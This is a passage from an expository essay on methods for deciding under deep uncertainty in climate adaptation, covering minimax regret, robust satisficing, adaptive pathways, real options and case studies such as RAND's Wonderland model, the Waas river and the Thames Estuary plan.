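One common rule, minimax regret, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. If the council considers only the first three futures, the adaptive plan is the clear choice, with a largest regret of 4. If the council adds future 4, in which its warning comes too late, the adaptive plan's largest regret rises to 12, and building now becomes the better choice, with a largest regret of 10. The choice changes because the council considered another future, although the plans and their costs stayed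 the same.

The council could instead use robust satisficing, which means setting a threshold, such as a loss of no more than 15, and choosing the plan that meets it in the widest range of futures. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes this as the standard of rational choice when people cannot sensibly maximise expected utility. Building now meets the threshold in all four futures, the adaptive plan meets it in three, and waiting meets it in two. Without future 4, building now and the adaptive plan would tie.

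The council compared the plans without describing a finished town or a sea level at which its work would be over. It had a direction (smaller losses are better) and, for the second rule, a threshold. It still needed a measure of loss, so somebody had to decide how many pounds a flooded home counts for. It also had to choose a period over which to add up the losses, so the planning horizon still affects the result. Finally, it needed a list of futures, and in this case that list determined which plan won.

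### Whether counting futures smuggles in probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing relies on the probabilities that its users say they lack. Finding the plan that succeeds in the "widest" range of futures requires a way to measure the range, and counting futures gives each one the same weight. Scoring the adaptive plan as meeting the threshold in three futures out of four is arithmetically the same as assuming the four are equally likely and giving the plan a 75 per cent chance of meeting it. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this in 1972, in one of the founding papers on robustness. A council that has no grounds for assigning probabilities therefore can't justify treating the futures as equally likely.

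The weights can decide the result. Suppose the council counts the futures in which each plan has a regret of 5 or less. Building now passes in futures 2, 3 and 4, and the adaptive plan passes in futures 1, 2 and 3, so they tie. If an analyst then splits future 1 in two, because the sea might stay low either because emissions are cut deeply or because the ice sheets prove stable, the adaptive plan wins by four futures to three, even though the losses are the same in both versions. Splitting future 4 instead would make building now the winner.

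Mogensen and Thorstad consider the possible reply that analysts can count probability distributions instead of futures, and call a plan robust if its expected result is acceptable under most of the distributions that the evidence allows. Some philosophers hold that poor evidence supports only a set of distributions, none of which is the correct one. On that view, the weight given to a distribution is not the probability that it is correct.

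However, users of these methods often say that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that one distribution is correct. The weights then reduce to ordinary probabilities, so someone who gives equal weight to a 10 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of a late signal is committed to a 20 per cent chance. The reply does not help with counting futures, since exactly one of them will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection "harder to evade" there.

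The objection to counting is sound, but it does not apply to the whole method. Minimax regret involves no counting, so listing a future twice does not change a plan's largest regret. Analysts can also show which probabilities would favour each plan, as Robalino and Lempert did. If futures 1 to 3 are equally likely, the adaptive plan has a lower expected loss than building now as long as the chance of future 4 is below 10 per cent. The council then has to judge only whether a late signal is more or less likely than that, although the threshold would change if the other three futures were not equally likely.

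A plan that is best on one guess at the probabilities can be poor, or even disastrous, on others that fit the evidence equally well. The adaptive plan, for example, has the lowest expected loss if future 4 has a 5 per cent chance, but not if it has a 20 per cent chance. The council would therefore face a difficulty if it simply made its best guess and chose the plan with the lowest expected loss, as John Broome recommends for climate policy.

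*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* offers a different defence of robust decision making and similar methods, treating them as working procedures for institutions rather than definitions of the right choice. Even if the right decision is always the one with the highest expected utility, calculating expected utilities may not be the best way to reach it. In the same way, parents who calculated the benefit of each kindness to their children might do worse than parents who acted out of love. Institutions have the staff and computers to run the methods, and they need a way for people with different opinions to deliberate together. But this defence depends on the methods working in practice, and Mogensen and Thorstad note that the methods are too new for anyone to have seen the long-run results of decisions made with them.

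### Why settle for good enough

A planner who wants robustness still needs a reason to prefer a plan that is robustly good enough to one that is robustly best. Herbert Simon originally argued for satisficing by observing that people searching for an option often stop at the first acceptable one to save effort. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that this reasoning does not justify robust satisficing, because planners have already found their options and are comparing them side by side.

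They suggest a justification that treats each future, or each probability distribution, as a voter and the plans as candidates. Choosing the plan that is best in the most futures is like plurality voting, where everyone votes for one favourite. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, where everyone votes for all the candidates they find acceptable. In futures 1 to 3 of the example, waiting is best or equal best twice, more often than either other plan, but it loses 30 in future 3 and comes last under robust satisficing with a threshold of 15.

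Plurality voting also lets similar candidates split the vote. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60 per cent of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40 per cent prefer the tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the subsidy and the 60 per cent split equally between them, the tax alone wins. This matters for planning because an analyst can divide almost any plan into as many versions as they like.

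Regret has a related weakness, because adding an option that the council would reject can change which of the other plans it chooses. Suppose the council, still considering only futures 1 to 3, adds the option of moving the whole district inland. This would lose 40 in future 1 and 30 in future 2, but only 2 in future 3, because the national government would pay for most of it. The council would reject this option, since its largest regret is 40. But the option lowers the best achievable loss in future 3 from 10 to 2, which raises the largest regret of the adaptive plan from 4 to 12, while that of building now stays at 10. The council would therefore switch from the adaptive plan to building now.

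Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed threshold and reject regret, the measure that RAND's researchers usually prefer. Those researchers have argued that regret suits decision makers who do not want their choices to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a catastrophe is bad whatever the alternatives were. If the planet became uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, regret would be zero despite the catastrophe.

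A fixed threshold ignores how far a plan misses it. Losses of 16 and 160 both fail a threshold of 15, although the town might survive only the smaller one. The result can also depend heavily on the threshold chosen. If the council lowered it from 15 to 9, building now would go from passing in every future to passing in none. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that approval voting may be better than plurality voting without being the best system, and other systems use no threshold. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

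A council can reduce the danger by applying several rules and checking whether they agree. If they disagree, as they may over the sea wall, the council should ask what it cares about. A town that could not recover from a loss of 20 has a good reason to set its threshold below 20, while one that could borrow to cover any of these losses has less reason to care about a threshold and more to care about total cost.

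### Who chooses the futures

Helgeson argues that these methods mainly help people frame a decision, and that framing becomes a larger part of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens. Philosophers usually start with a finished table of options, futures and results, and debate which rule to apply to it. In the sea-wall example, most of the argument would be about what to put in the table.

Helgeson raises a possible bias in scenario discovery. The two Californian boxes described where only one of the 24 strategies failed, so managers who used them to compare strategies would see the future in terms of the one the analysts had started with. The standard reply is that analysts can repeat the exercise starting from another strategy. Helgeson thinks this can give decision makers several useful views of a problem, but notes that it conflicts with the usual assumption in decision theory that they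 should settle on one description before choosing. The Red River study gives practical grounds for concern, because even subtle changes in how Quinn and colleagues posed the problem could significantly change which plans survived.

The people affected by a decision are supposed to help choose the uncertainties and measures at the start, but much depends on the experts who set the range of each input and on the agency that pays for the model. In another chapter of the book by Mearns and colleagues, Helgeson, Wendy Parker and Nancy Tuana argue that technical choices like these can serve some people's interests better than others', even when nobody intends it. For instance, if a flood model reports only the total damage to a city, residents who care about fairness cannot use it to see which neighbourhoods would bear the risk. The three recommend that researchers say whose needs a study serves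 and which errors they took most care to avoid.

Each side in a dispute can change which plan wins by adding a future to the list, and both may do so sincerely. Residents who fear flooding would want the council to include future 4, which makes building now the winner. Opponents of the high wall could propose a future 5, in which the ground beneath it proves unstable and the council has to rebuild it. Suppose building now then loses 25, waiting loses 5 and the adaptive plan loses 9. The regret of building now in that future is 20, so the adaptive plan, whose largest regret is still 12, wins again.

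RAND recommends making the futures as diverse as possible and including some that match each group's view of the world. This at least prevents one party from winning by leaving out the futures others fear, and publishing the list lets everyone see which future is decisive. But a list with no limits would be useless, because for any plan, someone can imagine a future in which it is a disaster. Analysts therefore need a test of plausibility, and most tests rely on the past. Robalino and Lempert required their futures to reproduce fifty years of economic history and allowed no technology to spread faster than the fastest on record. Such limits exclude anything unprecedented along with the fantasies.

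Evidence can settle part of the argument about future 4 for the sea wall. Engineers can estimate how long it would take to enlarge the wall, and tide gauge records can show how many years of readings it takes to tell a lasting rise from a run of stormy winters.

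## How adaptive pathways turn a lasting aim into dated decisions

The adaptive plan in the sea-wall example protected the town only if the council enlarged the low wall before the sea rose too far. Planners who use adaptive pathways work out the timing of such steps in advance, so even an aim with no end date leads to decisions due at particular times.

The best-known version comes from *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat, who worked at Dutch universities and the water research institute Deltares. They built the method from two earlier ones.

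### The two parent methods

Walker and colleagues proposed adaptive policymaking in 2001. It grew out of RAND's technique of searching a plan for the assumptions that could make it fail. Planners write a basic plan and take some precautions at once to protect it, such as reducing a harm that the plan will probably cause. They also prepare responses for later and choose signposts to monitor. Each signpost has a trigger, the value at which a response must begin. The response may be a small correction, or a complete reassessment if the plan's main assumptions have proved false. However, adaptive policymaking gave planners little help in deciding the order of actions, or whether to guard against a danger now or wait for a warning.

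The 2013 method takes its ordering of policies from adaptation pathways, the other approach it combines. Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring pathways for sustainable water management in river deltas*, tried this approach on an imaginary river modelled on a branch of the Rhine. They simulated a hundred years of weather and river management many times over. They recorded when each policy stopped meeting its objectives, then tested which others could replace it, and drew the sensible sequences on a single map. The map shows a government its possible routes but not how to prepare for one or stay on it, so the 2013 method adds the precautions, signposts and triggers of adaptive policymaking.

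### From objectives to a route map

Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and ter Maat illustrated their method with a simplified study of the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake that stores fresh water for much of the country.

Planners begin by defining success. The Dutch government wanted to prevent floods and secure fresh water "for generations ahead". Haasnoot and colleagues turned this aim into a test covering the next hundred years: no floods, a water shortage no more than once in ten years, and no harm to nature.

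Planners then look for the adaptation threshold of the present policy, the condition at which the policy stops meeting its objectives. *Accounting for the effects of climate change*, guidance for British government analysts, gives the example of a railway station that needs more efficient cooling before summer temperatures consistently exceed 36°C. Planners use scenarios to estimate when the condition will occur, and a rough estimate is enough, such as "in about 50 years, but no sooner than 40 and no later than 60". At the IJsselmeer, the present policy looked adequate for about 30 years.

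The third step is to assemble possible actions and find the threshold of each. Raising the lake slightly, within the existing infrastructure, would be enough until the 2050s. A larger rise, with rebuilt infrastructure, would be enough until some time between 2070 and 2090. If farmers switched to crops that tolerate salt or drought, supplies could last beyond 2100.

Planners can now draw the map, laid out like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its threshold, and stations mark where planners can change to another line. Planners leave out illogical routes, such as starting with the largest works, because those works may never be needed and the government could still build them later.

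Every route on the map meets the same minimum standard, so people have to choose between them by other criteria, such as cost and side effects. Haasnoot and colleagues drew preferred routes for three groups: people who trust the government to control water, people who put the environment and equality first, and people who rely on markets and new technology. All three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step, though their routes diverged later in the century.

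The plan lists what to do now and which later options to protect. A large rise in the lake's level would not be necessary before about 2080, but new buildings near the shore could obstruct it, so the government might restrict building long before then. Finally, planners set signposts and triggers, carry out the first actions and monitor the results. They take the other actions only when a trigger is reached.

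Haasnoot and colleagues describe the routes as different ways of reaching the same point in the future, but that point is only a planning horizon. Backcasting, a different method, does use an endpoint, because planners describe a desirable future and reason backwards to the steps that would produce it. Planners using adaptive pathways also reason backwards, but from the point at which a measure will fail.

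The method needs a precise standard, but Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes prefer to keep their targets vague. The standard chosen can change the dates considerably. Later model runs suggested that the dates on the lake's map fitted a stricter target of one shortage in a hundred years. Under a target of one shortage in ten years, the present policy might last about 50 years instead of 30.

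### Working out when to decide

Suppose a city wants to keep the chance of a sea flood in any year below one in a thousand. Its engineers calculate that the present defence meets this standard until the sea has risen by 50 cm. The lead time for a replacement, from the decision to a working defence, is 20 years. If the sea rises at a steady rate,

time until the decision is due = (50 cm ÷ rate) − lead time

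trigger = 50 cm − (rate × lead time)

The second formula subtracts the rise that will occur while the city builds. The table applies both formulas to three rates. The last column shows what happens if the city fixes its trigger at 30 cm whatever the rate.

| Rate of rise | Threshold reached | Decision due | Matching trigger | Replacement ready with a fixed 30 cm trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | year 100 | year 80 | 40 cm | year 80, 20 years early |
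| 10 mm a year | year 50 | year 30 | 30 cm | year 50, on time |
| 20 mm a year | year 25 | year 5 | 10 cm | year 35, 10 years late |

A trigger of 10 cm would be safe at all three rates. But if the sea rose at only 5 mm a year, the city would reach that trigger in year 20 and start building 60 years before it had to.

The city could instead shorten the lead time by designing the replacement and obtaining planning permission in advance. The remaining work might then take only ten years. The matching trigger for the fastest rate would be 30 cm, so the fixed trigger would be early enough in all three cases.

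Acceleration is harder to plan for. Suppose the sea rises at 5 mm a year for 40 years and then at 20 mm a year. By year 40 it has risen 20 cm, and the remaining 30 cm will take only 15 years. Even if the city noticed the change immediately and began a 20-year project, it would finish five years late. The University of Southampton, describing a research project on sea defences, says that adaptive plans work only if planners detect an acceleration, decide promptly and have enough lead time left.

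The city could turn its aim into a date because it had a standard, a measurable signpost and an estimate of the lead time. Its residents did not need to agree on a forecast first. Those who expect the sea to rise 5 mm a year and those who expect 20 mm can accept the same formulas, although they may disagree about how much to spend before the tide gauge shows who is right.

The standard reflects a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Residents might demand a stricter standard, which the present defence could meet only until the sea had risen 40 cm. With the sea rising 10 mm a year, the decision would then be due in year 20 instead of year 30. When the replacement is finished, the engineers work out how much sea-level rise it can withstand and repeat the calculation, so the aim has no end date.

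The city can use the formulas to work out when to decide, but its choice of what to build still depends on how it weighs cost against its other objectives.

### Choosing what to measure

In the fastest case, the decision is due in year 5. If the city needs ten years of readings to distinguish 20 mm a year from 10 mm, it will learn the rate five years too late. The city therefore needs signposts that change early and clearly.

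Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, distinguish signposts that track how well a system is performing, such as flood damage, from those that track its surroundings, such as sea level. Flood damage may do more to convince politicians, because it is what the defences are supposed to prevent. But it also depends on where people build, among other things, so a trend in sea level often shows up sooner. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend signposts that people can measure, that leave time for a response, that rarely give false alarms or miss real changes, and that convince the people who have to act.

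The most feared events are often poor signposts because they are rare. Peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a short record reveals little about the climate. In the 2012 simulations, natural climate variability appeared to matter more for decisions than climate change did. A city that waits for a serious flood may therefore act too early after a few unlucky years or too late after a few lucky ones. Trends usually show up sooner in averages than in extremes, and average global sea level gives a clearer signal than sea level on one coast.

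Planners can also add a warning before the trigger. Traverse Environmental (2022), in a paper for a coastal strategy in New Zealand, calls this a signal and places the trigger after it, early enough for people to act before the threshold. In the 50 cm example, a signal could prompt the city to start design work and consult residents, which would shorten the lead time without committing the city to construction.

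### Paying to keep options open

Path dependency means that earlier choices affect which later ones are available, or how much they cost. At the IJsselmeer, the government could respond to a rising sea by letting the lake rise too, so that surplus water still drained away by gravity. Or it could hold the lake at its current level and install much larger pumps. Pumping looked cheaper, but choosing it to prevent floods would rule out raising the lake to store more fresh water for droughts. Simmons warned about this kind of dead end. Planners who have drawn the map can see it coming, but only if they thought of the route that would be blocked.

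Keeping a route open usually costs money. Suppose the city can reserve a strip of land behind its defence, at a cost of £5 million in lost development. If it doesn't, people will build houses there, and widening the defence later would mean spending £30 million to buy and demolish them. If a pound counts the same whenever the city spends it, reserving the land is worthwhile when the chance of needing it is more than one in six.

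The answer changes if the city discounts future costs, counting them for less the later they fall. If it would not need the land for 50 years and discounts at 3 per cent a year, the £30 million counts as only about £6.8 million today, and reserving the land is worthwhile only if the chance of needing it is above 73 per cent. The discount rate therefore largely determines how much the city will pay now to protect choices that later generations might want, even if its aim has no end date.

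### Putting a price on flexibility

Real options analysis extends this kind of calculation to sequences of decisions. In finance, an option gives an investor the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset later. Investors pay for this right because it lets them watch the market before deciding. The same idea applies to physical investments. A town that has not built a sea wall can build one later, and CoastAdapt's *Real options for coastal adaptation* points out that the town may meanwhile find a better design or learn that it needs no wall.

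Waiting also delays a project's benefits. The MEDIATION Project's *Decision Support Methods for Climate Change Adaption*, a 2013 briefing from a European research programme, gives an example. An investment made now has an expected return of €25 million. If the investor waits until the main uncertainty is resolved, and then invests only if conditions are good, the expected return is €37.5 million. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, that return is worth €30.6 million today if the wait is three years, so waiting is better. If the wait is eight years, it is worth only about €22 million, so investing now is better.

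Flexibility can also justify building a first stage without committing to a second. The British guidance compares two walls, assuming that high and low climate impacts are equally likely. The standard wall costs 100. The upgradeable wall costs 60 now and another 50 if the government upgrades it later. Either wall prevents damage worth 170 if impacts are high, and none if they are low. The table also includes the case where the government builds both stages of the upgradeable wall whatever happens.

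| Plan | Net benefit, high impacts | Net benefit, low impacts | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wall | 70 | −100 | −15 |
| Upgradeable wall, upgraded only if needed | 60 | −60 | 0 |
| Upgradeable wall, always upgraded | 60 | −110 | −25 |

The guidance's result of +5 for the upgradeable wall depends on a net benefit of 70 under high impacts, but its own figures give 60. With 60, the upgradeable wall is still better than the standard one, but no better than building nothing.

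Kim et al. (2022) explain that splitting a large investment into stages lowers the initial cost and lets planners choose the size and timing of later stages when they know more. The total cost can be higher, however, as it is here (110 instead of 100). The Treasury published an earlier version of the wall example in 2009, and the MEDIATION Project reproduces it. The upgradeable wall does much better, at +10 against −25, but in the example it also provides twice the flood protection. If both walls gave the same protection, the standard wall would do better. A flexible plan can therefore be the worse choice, and analysts should check that any advantage they find comes from flexibility.

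A more basic difficulty is that the calculation uses probabilities. Kwakkel (2020), in *Is real options analysis fit for purpose in supporting climate adaptation planning*, argues that such probabilities are meaningless over the long periods of climate adaptation. He also objects that the value of flexibility depends on what analysts compare it with. In the wall example, the flexible plan is worth 15 more than the standard wall, 25 more than always upgrading, and the same as not building. His third objection is that an expected value may not describe any possible future. The upgradeable wall has an expected value of zero, but the government would either gain 60 or lose 60.

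CoastAdapt acknowledges that real options analysis assumes uncertainty that may be resolved over time, rather than deep uncertainty. Wreford, Dittrich and van der Pol (2020), in *The added value of real options analysis for climate change adaptation*, defend a newer form of the method, in which analysts value flexibility separately under different scenarios without combining the results into one precise figure. *A novel illustration of real options analysis* describes how researchers used the method within adaptive pathways for actual decisions in New Zealand, in a flood plan and a coastal strategy that both looked a hundred years ahead.

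Kwakkel's objections are strongest against a single figure for the value of flexibility. Analysts can instead report which probabilities would favour each plan, as Robalino and Lempert did for climate policy. In the wall example, building nothing has the highest expected value if the chance of high impacts is below 50 per cent, the upgradeable wall if it is between 50 and 80 per cent, and the standard wall if it is above 80 per cent.

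## Experiments on simulated futures and with human subjects

The sea-wall examples had a handful of futures and invented costs. Researchers have also tried the methods on computer models with thousands of futures and tested whether people choose differently when they see several futures instead of one forecast. The aim of the most ambitious computer experiment, a century of improvement for the whole world, was close to Kelly's.

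### A century of progress in a simple model

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) asks what governments should do in the near term to secure both economic growth and a healthy environment in the twenty-first century. It adapts a simple model called Wonderland, which divides the world into a rich North and a poorer South and tracks income, births, deaths and pollution. Pollution above a certain level damages the environment's capacity to support people, and nobody in the model knows that level until pollution crosses it. Later decision makers who notice the damage choose new policies according to their own values.

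Much depends on the rate of economic growth and the rate of decoupling, which is how fast pollution per unit of output falls. Pollution rises whenever growth outpaces decoupling. In the United States, decoupling was negative between 1890 and 1930 because industry became dirtier as it grew.

Lempert and colleagues compared centuries by the average yearly improvement in income per head and length of life. Higher scores are better on this measure, but it sets no final target. Measured worldwide, the twentieth century scored 2.1 per cent a year overall and 3 per cent in its second half, but less than 1 per cent in the 1930s and 1940s. Because people disagree about what counts as better, the team used four versions of the measure. Two covered only the North and two covered the whole world, and one of each pair also counted environmental damage. A robust strategy had to do well on all four.

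The measures discounted later years. At the 2 per cent rate used to score past centuries, a change in the hundredth year counts about 14 per cent as much as the same change today. Someone who shares MacAskill's concern for the distant future would want a different measure.

The first sixteen strategies sped up decoupling by a fixed amount, between zero and four percentage points a year in each region. All of them had very large regret in many futures. Weaker strategies did too little when economic growth outpaced decoupling, and stronger ones wasted money when pollution would have fallen anyway.

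The team tested one of the sixteen strategies, an extra percentage point in both regions, in Wonderland's versions of three published scenarios: a conventional future, a collapse of institutions and a transition to new values. It did well in all three on every measure, and even turned the collapse into something like the conventional future. But small changes to the assumptions behind the collapse made the strategy fail badly, which a planner who tested only those three scenarios would not have discovered.

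The team then tried adaptive strategies. Under "No Increase", governments adjusted their policies every year so that, from 2010, decoupling kept pace with growth. This strategy did well until a computer search found its worst future, in which the environment was very resilient but cutting pollution in the South cost ten times as much as in the past. Governments kept to the target and wrecked the South's economy. The world's score, counting the environment, was −7 per cent a year. Another strategy would have achieved 6 per cent, so the regret was 13 percentage points.

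"Safety Valve" had the same target, but governments relaxed it whenever the cost exceeded 1 per cent of a region's output. Lempert and colleagues judged this strategy robust, although it too had a worst future, in which pollution was expensive to cut and the population was very sensitive to environmental damage. Because governments relaxed the target, pollution kept growing and epidemics followed. Safety Valve scored −10 per cent a year in that future, while the best alternative, a looser target that governments enforced whatever the cost, scored −2 per cent.

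This future illustrates Mogensen and Thorstad's complaint about regret. The best alternative has zero regret in it, even though conditions get worse for a century.

Safety Valve had a regret above two points in 51 of 2,278 futures. Lempert and colleagues asked how much likelier each of those 51 would have to be than each of the others before a different strategy became the better bet. The answer was nearly ten times. If k is that ratio, S the number of futures in which the strategy succeeds and F the number in which it fails, the failing futures have a combined probability of

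kF ÷ (S + kF).

With 51 failures, 2,227 successes and a ratio just under ten, this comes to roughly 18 per cent. People who think the danger is well below that can agree on Safety Valve without agreeing on an exact figure. However, the calculation weights the futures within each group equally, so the objection to counting futures applies here too.

The team also asked RAND colleagues, standing in for the public, to think of surprises that might defeat the strategy. The colleagues suggested a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares nothing for nature. A breakthrough makes early spending on pollution less useful, so it lowered the ratio from nearly ten to five, which brings the combined probability down to about 12 per cent.

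Lempert and colleagues offered the experiment as a demonstration, not as policy advice. Their model had no schools, wars or separate countries, and its governments could do little in the near term except speed up decoupling. Even so, the experiment bears on MacAskill's charge that a direction gives too little guidance. The team could reject all sixteen fixed strategies without describing an ideal society. The remaining choice was whether to limit the cost of preventing a catastrophe, which depended on how likely people thought the catastrophe was.

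### Two methods on the same river

Lempert's team used only robust decision making. In *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) applied both methods to the Waas, the imaginary river modelled on a branch of the Rhine, to find out whether adaptive pathways would lead to a different plan. They considered twenty measures, including higher dikes, more room for the river, floating houses and earlier evacuation, and judged plans by deaths, flood damage and cost over a hundred years. The futures differed in climate, how far towns spread and how easily dikes failed.

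For robust decision making, the researchers first simulated 5,000 futures in which nobody took any measures. Damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of them, and scenario discovery traced 91 per cent of these failures to severe climate change combined with growing towns. The researchers then tested several measures, looked for the conditions in which the best ones still failed, and improved those measures.

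Testing fourteen policies in 70,000 simulation runs led to an adaptive plan. The government first raises the dikes to withstand a flow expected once in 500 years, then raises them to the once-in-1,000-years standard if a signpost indicates severe climate change. The signpost is the number of days a year when the river runs unusually low, averaged over thirty years. The plan uses low water to guide flood protection because earlier work on the Rhine had found it to be one of the best indicators of a changing climate.

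For adaptive pathways, a computer searched for good sequences of up to three measures. It tested 1,000 sequences in 200 futures each and kept eleven that no other sequence beat on every objective. Kwakkel and colleagues drew these as route maps. For example, raising the dikes first would be enough for 50 to 75 years, while a small or medium-sized scheme to give the river more room would be enough for only a few years.

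One method therefore produced a single plan and the other a map of eleven routes. Raising the dikes to the once-in-1,000-years standard was the only solution that appeared in both analyses. But when Kwakkel and colleagues scored the single plan on the same objectives as the eleven routes, none of the routes beat it on every objective. The methods had produced different compromises between cost and safety.

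Some of the difference came from how the researchers set up the comparison. The pathways moved to the next measure only after a flood had caused a specified level of harm within the past five years. Under the other plan, the low-water signpost could trigger a response before a disaster. Kwakkel and colleagues learned during the first analysis that this signpost was useful but did not include it in the search for pathways, though they suggest doing so in future. They conclude that the methods complement each other, since scenario discovery shows which dangers to monitor and the search for pathways covers far more combinations of measures.

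They also found that robust decision making leaves much to the judgment of the analyst, who decides which failures to examine and how to repair the plan. Another analyst might have tried other measures after the first round and arrived at a different plan.

### When measures of robustness disagree

Analysts can rank the same plans differently across the same futures if they use different measures of robustness. In the sea-wall example with futures 1 to 3, the adaptive plan did best on regret. But a council that looks only at each plan's largest loss would prefer to build now, because that plan loses at most 10 and the adaptive plan can lose 14. Unlike regret, the largest loss doesn't account for the waste of building a high wall that turns out to be unnecessary.

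McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, examined how often such disagreements occur. They compared the plans in each of three cases two at a time and recorded whether a pair of measures favored the same plan. The table shows the results for two pairs of measures. "Best worst case" means preferring the plan whose worst result is least bad, and "best best case" the plan whose best result is highest.

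| Objective | Plans | Futures | Best worst case and smallest maximum regret agree | Best worst case and best best case agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide: reliable water supply | 72 | 125 | 46% | 49% |
| Lake Como: avoiding floods | 19 | 28 | 98% | 49% |
| Lake Como: irrigation | 19 | 28 | 90% | 68% |
| Waas: flood damage | 11 | 3,000 | 98% | 95% |
| Waas: deaths | 11 | 3,000 | 89% | 82% |

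In Adelaide, a planner who judged plans by their worst cases and one who judged them by regret would have agreed about half the time, as often as by chance. On the Waas, they would almost always have agreed about flood damage. McPhail and colleagues explain that agreement depends partly on the plans. If one plan does better than another in every future, the method of combining the results hardly matters. Disagreement becomes likely when each plan does better in some futures and worse in others, which is also when people most need help choosing.

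The RAND experiment produced a disagreement of this kind. In most of a later sample of 5,000 futures, Safety Valve had lower regret than No Increase, but No Increase had the lowest maximum regret of all the strategies compared. A government that applied the minimax regret rule to that sample would therefore have chosen No Increase over Safety Valve, the strategy that Lempert and colleagues recommended. Yet the earlier computer search had found a regret of 13 points for No Increase and only 8 for Safety Valve. The largest regret found for a strategy depends on how thoroughly analysts search for bad futures.

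McPhail and colleagues suggest choosing the measure to suit the decision. A city that must not run out of water has a threshold, so its planners should count the futures in which supply meets demand. If they also worry about paying for a desalination plant that nobody needs, they should measure regret in terms of cost. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares five measures on European energy policy and recommends using several at once.

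Both remedies still require judgement, but officials can learn from whether the measures agree. If one plan comes first on every reasonable measure, the choice of measure doesn't matter. If not, the officials can see that they are arguing about caution and waste rather than the climate. McPhail and colleagues also cite earlier work that found less conflict, a 2007 comparison by Lempert and Collins in which maximising expected utility, taking precautions and minimising regret led to similar results.

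### Whether people choose differently

Computer experiments compare plans, but someone then has to choose one. Few experiments have tested how scenarios affect people's judgement, and early ones used students. Two experiments, published in 1993 and 1996, reached opposite conclusions about whether scenarios make people more confident.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) tested something closer to robust decision making. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future, using a computer tool that encouraged them to explore a wide range of options. The tool presented the uncertainty to one group as a set of scenarios and to the other as a forecast based on best-estimate probabilities.

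Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to pick a strategy that did well across the full range of futures. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to this group's greater attention to the worst futures.

The researchers started from a broader hypothesis. According to the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Subaward*, a description of the project, earlier work suggested that scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional and adaptive options. The experiment gives little support to that part of the hypothesis, since the scenarios changed what people chose but not how they explored. But the tool prompted both groups to explore, which may have hidden an effect that would appear when people have to think of the options themselves.

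Whether the scenario group chose better is also debatable. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the Center for Climate Systems Research's summary of the planned experiment, describes finding the successful adaptive strategy as making the "right" decision. That is reasonable if the forecast's probabilities are unreliable. If they are reliable, a strategy with a higher average result may be the right one even though it does badly in a few unlikely futures. The experiment is therefore good evidence that scenarios make people more cautious, but weaker evidence that they help people choose better. People who focus on the worst case may also give it too much weight when it is far-fetched.

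Planning games come closer to real decisions, because the players are often the officials who will make them. In 2017 Judy Lawrence and Marjolijn Haasnoot described a game used in New Zealand in which players managed an imaginary river through decades of uncertain climate. They reported that the game helped persuade officials to adopt adaptive pathways for a real flood plan. This is weaker evidence than the fishery experiment, because no comparable group made the same decisions without the game. The officials' interest might have come from the game, the enthusiasm of the people running it, or their existing concerns about flooding. Haasnoot had also helped invent the adaptive pathways method. Persuading officials to adopt the method also doesn't show that it improves their decisions.

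### Planners who always act on the trigger

In the Waas simulation, the computer starts the next measure whenever the rule calls for it, without any minister disputing the readings or postponing the work until after an election. Kwakkel and colleagues acknowledge that they compared both the written plans and the process of writing them, but not how the plans would perform once a government adopted them.

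A simulation that leaves out delays in deciding makes waiting for a signal look safer than it is, and so favours adaptive plans over building now. The city with the 30 cm trigger, for example, has just enough time to build if the sea rises 10 mm a year. If its council argues for six years after the sea reaches the trigger, the new defence will be six years late, and the sea will already be 6 cm above the level the old one can safely withstand.

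Lempert and colleagues varied how well future decision makers noticed environmental damage and how much they cared about it, and found that both strongly affected whether Safety Valve succeeded. But the governments in the model still followed whichever near-term strategy the team had given them. Under No Increase, they kept to their target while the South's economy collapsed, which an elected government would be unlikely to do. Under Safety Valve, they always knew the true cost of cutting pollution. In practice, much of that information would come from the industries that pay for the cuts, and those industries could get the target relaxed by exaggerating the cost.

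Laboratory subjects face even less pressure. A subject who recommends strict fishing limits does not have to defend them to crews who would lose their jobs, or keep them in force through ten years in which the worst case never happens.

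## Two long-running flood plans: the Thames Estuary and the Dutch delta

Real governments, unlike simulated ones, can ignore a trigger or argue about it for years. For more than a decade, the British government has used adaptive pathways in its plan for the Thames Estuary, and the Dutch government has used them in its national Delta Programme. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2017), in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*, describe these as the first practical applications of the approach and two of the largest. They worked on the two programmes, so they know the details but also have a stake in how the programmes are judged.

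### The Thames plan of 2012

When low pressure and strong winds push a surge of North Sea water into the Thames at high tide, the river can flood much of London. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, counts 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes behind the estuary's defences. The best known defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates near Woolwich in use since the early 1980s. Operators close it before a dangerous tide and open it afterwards. It is high enough to protect central London against a tide with a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year.

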